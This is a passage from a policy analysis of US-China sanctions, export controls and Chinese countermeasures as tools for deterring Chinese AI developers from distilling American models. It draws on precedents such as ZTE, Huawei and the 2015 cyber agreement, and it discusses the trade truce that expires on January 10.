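| Relief | OFAC can remove a company; the Act sets no conditions | The company can apply after stopping, removing the danger and paying compensation |
| Exemptions for others | OFAC can license transactions | Chinese parties can ask the ministry to approve a transaction |

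The phrase "actual threat" in the Chinese draft would let the ministry act before any harm occurred. Steptoe calls this a notable difference from PAIPA, but the gap is narrower because PAIPA also covers a theft that is only "reasonably likely" to result in a significant threat. PAIPA reaches more of the people around a thief, since the Chinese draft has no clause that would cover a seed investor like MiraclePlus. However, the draft would let the ministry stop a company's exports to China, while PAIPA's exception for imported goods rules out the equivalent American measure. The draft does not mention freezing assets but allows "other necessary measures".

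The draft would let the ministry impose penalties without first meeting a stated standard of proof, holding a hearing or giving notice. It also doesn't provide for court review, according to The Legal 500's *China's Ministry Of Commerce Proposes Sanctions On Foreign Companies* (2026). PAIPA doesn't require a hearing either, but its targets can sue.

The draft also does not specify whether it covers secrets that foreign-owned companies hold in China, or conduct entirely outside the country. If the final rules cover conduct abroad, a Chinese AI developer that accuses a former engineer of taking training methods to a laboratory in California could take the dispute to the ministry without suing. The Legal 500 advises American companies considering a trade-secret claim against a Chinese business to assume that it may respond with a report to the ministry. American AI developers would have to consider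 this risk before helping officials build a case.

If the State Department treated answers collected in bulk from a model as a trade secret, Chinese officials could apply the same theory to American companies that distilled a closed Chinese model. They would have a much weaker case over open-weight models, because the developers have made the weights public.

### Lists and countermeasures already in force

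China can retaliate without the new rules. In 2020 its commerce ministry created the Unreliable Entity List for foreign companies that harm China's interests, break off normal business with Chinese companies or discriminate against them. In April 2025 the ministry added 11 American entities, banning them from trade with China and from new investment there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). A company on this list can lose its Chinese customers, whereas a company on the American Entity List can still sell to Americans.

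China's separate export control list is closer to the American one. It names foreign parties that may not receive Chinese dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. China put 16 American entities on the list in April 2025 but has since suspended those bans, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

The ministry used the export control list again in June 2026. On June 8 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and about two dozen other companies to its 1260H list. Five days later the ministry warned that if Chinese companies were not treated fairly, China would "inevitably retaliate resolutely and forcefully", according to Reuters' *China 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms*. On June 22 it banned dual-use exports to ten American entities, including the drone maker Red Cat and the rare-earth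 producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ban also prohibits people in other countries from passing Chinese-made dual-use items on to them, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, adopted in June 2021, is China's closest equivalent to blocking. It lets the government refuse visas, freeze property in China and bar people there from dealing with a target. Targets can include anyone who helps, even indirectly, to make or carry out foreign measures that the government considers discriminatory, as well as their senior managers and close relatives. An American developer that lobbied for sanctions on a Chinese competitor could fall within that wording.

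### Obeying one government and offending the other

The 2021 law also affects companies that obey American sanctions. Suppose OFAC blocked Moonshot, a customer of a European bank with a branch in Shanghai. The bank could face American penalties if it kept Moonshot's accounts open and cleared dollar payments for it. But if it closed the accounts, Moonshot could sue it in a Chinese court, because the law forbids any organisation to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies and lets those companies claim damages.

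PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, faced conflicting American and Chinese demands over cotton from Xinjiang. American law presumes that goods from the region involve forced labour and bars their import, so PVH could not ship clothes made from that cotton to its American shops. In February 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry put PVH on the Unreliable Entity List after accusing it of unfairly boycotting Xinjiang cotton.

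Companies in this position can sometimes get permission from one side. A bank could ask OFAC for a licence to wind down its dealings with Moonshot slowly. Under the draft trade-secret rules, a Chinese supplier could ask the ministry to approve a sale to a penalised American company. Many businesses avoid a direct conflict by citing credit risk or commercial reasons when they drop a sanctioned customer. This is safer when a bank drops a small start-up than when it drops Alibaba, because Alibaba's size would make the real reason obvious.

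### Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

China's strongest bargaining tool is its supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chips and weapons. On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, China announced controls on foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The controls also covered subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by listed foreign companies, similar to the Affiliates Rule.

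Trump threatened China with an additional 100 percent tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on October 30. Under the resulting deal, China suspended the October controls and promised general licences for exports of rare earths and several other minerals to American users. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The deal also covered tariffs, soybeans, shipping and fentanyl, but Crowell & Moring says the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for the rare earth relief.

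The exchange was unusual because American officials had traditionally refused to bargain over export controls, arguing that the controls protect national security. It also left China with most of its power over mineral supplies. The White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, but Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed at the United States. General licensing and a ban on exports to American military users remain in place.

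The two governments extended the truce in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington, but only until January 10, 2027. Einar Tangen, an analyst in Beijing, called the extension "a temporary sandbag" in Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* (2026). China has suspended a separate ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If the truce lapsed, that suspension would still have 17 days to run, so China could still threaten to restore the ban.

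### What January 10 means for an AI developer

The truce already affects who gets listed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, has tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing, according to sources cited by The Straits Times. The administration held back DeepSeek's listing, among others. The interagency committee had also approved listing at least 75 Chinese entities in chipmaking, chip equipment and AI, one source said. Since the committee has already voted, BIS could publish these listings quickly if the administration changed its mind.

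If the truce lapses on January 10, the main reason for not listing DeepSeek will weaken, and the Affiliates Rule will return unless BIS suspends it again. A listing would then cover DeepSeek's majority-owned foreign subsidiaries from the day BIS published it. But China could also bring back its rare-earth controls. American officials would have to weigh punishing an AI developer against the harm to American makers of cars, missiles and the data-centre equipment that American AI companies buy.

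An extension seems at least as likely. China's commerce ministry hopes to settle one in high-level contacts before the end of the year, according to Global Times' *China, US extend Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement to Jan 10* (2026), and Xi is expected to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In February the Pentagon published its list of Chinese military companies and immediately withdrew it, then released an updated one in June, after Trump had visited Beijing, as Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing's Military* reports. It would be surprising if Washington listed a well-known developer just before the Miami meeting. However, in late November Washington announced a plan for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, which could spoil the talks even without a dispute over AI.

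Extending the truce would not rule out every penalty. The truce survived the October sanctions on MiraclePlus and the new chip rule in November. It has also survived, so far, the listing of Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, both based in Singapore. Officials seem able to act against small companies, or companies outside mainland China, without unacceptable diplomatic damage. Penalizing DeepSeek would be much more provocative because the company is a source of national pride.

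Chinese companies may also expect their government to negotiate an end to penalties against them. In April 2018 Commerce banned American suppliers from dealing with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Trump intervened after speaking to Xi, and Commerce lifted the ban in July, but ZTE had to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The rescue gave other large companies a reason to expect help. A penalty that a president may bargain away is less likely to deter a developer from distilling than one that will last.

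### The sanctions threat of 2015

American officials have used a threat of sanctions once before to get a promise from China about stolen technology. Obama signed the cyber sanctions order in April 2015. In late August, weeks before Xi was due in Washington, The Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacked trade secrets. China sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On September 25 the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The United States did not impose the sanctions.

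The security company FireEye found that break-ins by groups it believed were based in China fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. It dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for hacking American companies, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces, which employed many of the hackers. The threat of sanctions may have reinforced a decline that had already begun.

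There was also evidence of cheating. CrowdStrike, another security company, said it saw hackers linked to the Chinese government try to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The promise seems to have reduced the hacking for a few years at most.

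A similar promise about distillation would be harder to get and enforce. The hackers of 2015 worked largely for the Chinese state, which could order them to stop. Private developers carry out distillation, and the American agencies claim only that the Chinese government is probably aware of it. Xi would have to promise to police companies that his commerce ministry says have done nothing wrong. China would probably also ask the United States to stop its own companies from distilling Chinese models.

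### What the Entity List did to Huawei

The effect of a listing depends heavily on which goods it covers. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, yet the company's revenue grew by 19 percent that year and by nearly 4 percent in 2020. Huawei had stockpiled parts, and factories in Taiwan could still make many of the chips it designed. In August 2020 BIS extended the controls to foreign-made chips. Revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, to 637 billion yuan, partly because Huawei had sold its Honor phone business.

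Huawei did not cut its research spending in response. It spent 143 billion yuan in 2021, slightly more than the year before, although that now took 22 percent of its revenue. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan. DeepSeek and Zhipu now build systems on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The effect of a listing on companies in general can't be judged from Huawei alone, which had far more money and state backing than most. Comparing listed and unlisted companies is also difficult, because BIS tends to pick companies that are already advancing in fields the Chinese government subsidises. If their research spending rises after a listing, it might have risen anyway.

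The evidence on the American side is better. In 2024 Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. These suppliers often dropped other Chinese customers too, including some that were not targets, and did not find replacements at home or in friendly countries. Their market value fell by about $130 billion in total. The study suggests that a listing discourages trade well beyond the named company, which harms American sellers and Chinese companies that did nothing wrong.

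### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Reuters reported on November 26, 2026 (carried by The Business Times) that Zhipu and Moonshot were struggling to keep to their release schedules. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and still hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One person familiar with the matter said the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

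Moonshot released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 at six-month intervals, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. Its next flagship, K4, might now not appear until around the middle of 2027, according to a person familiar with its operations. Moonshot has been looking for computing capacity in Europe, where the November rule also applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

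The sources are anonymous, and their claims about computing are only forecasts. The chip rule had been in force for a week when Reuters published, so it is very unlikely to have caused the earlier delays. Training a model with about 3 trillion parameters is also difficult enough to run late without American interference. Safeguards against distillation are a more plausible cause of the delays, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been tightening theirs for months, and sources close to both companies blamed the safeguards.

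Reuters did not report that sanctions or listings had slowed either company, and BIS has not listed either one over distillation. The delays are therefore evidence that technical defences work, and perhaps that chip limits will work, but they are not evidence that penalties for copying work.

Zhipu has also found a partial way around its shortage of computing power. Three days before the report, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models several times as large. If that is right, the shortage has pushed the company to use its computing power more efficiently. Its customers will be able to judge the claim better than its engineers.

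### Deterrence and self-reliance

Nobody has yet punished a company for distillation, so the best evidence on deterrence is what developers did after the threats of 2026. Much of the copying that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in September took place between May and July, after the White House memorandum, and the copying OpenAI reported was heaviest just after Bessent's threat. Better detection may account for some of the increase in Anthropic's figures, but the threats did not stop the copying that summer.

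The developers may have judged that Washington would not act, and so far it has not. A sanction might change their minds, especially at companies that want foreign investors or customers. Technical defences have had a more visible effect, but Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead, so one company's defences partly move the problem to its competitors.

Export penalties may also encourage Chinese companies to do without American chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but that moving to domestic hardware could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge said China still cannot supply enough computing capacity for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for showing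 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. The Chinese government was already promoting domestic chips, so American penalties would only speed up that change.

Cutting off a developer's chips does not stop distillation, because a developer using Huawei processors can still collect Claude's answers through disguised accounts. It may even want them more, because good training data from a stronger model replaces some of the computing and experimentation it can no longer do. Domestic chips would protect the developer from the Entity List but would not make it less dependent on American models.

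A penalty gives a company a reason to stop copying only if stopping brings relief, as ZTE's reforms did. The November chip rule provides no such incentive because it applies whether or not a developer has copied anything. A listing for distillation could provide one if officials said what would end the listing, such as an audit of training data. They would need to make this offer while the developer still wanted American technology and before it had rebuilt its systems around Chinese chips.
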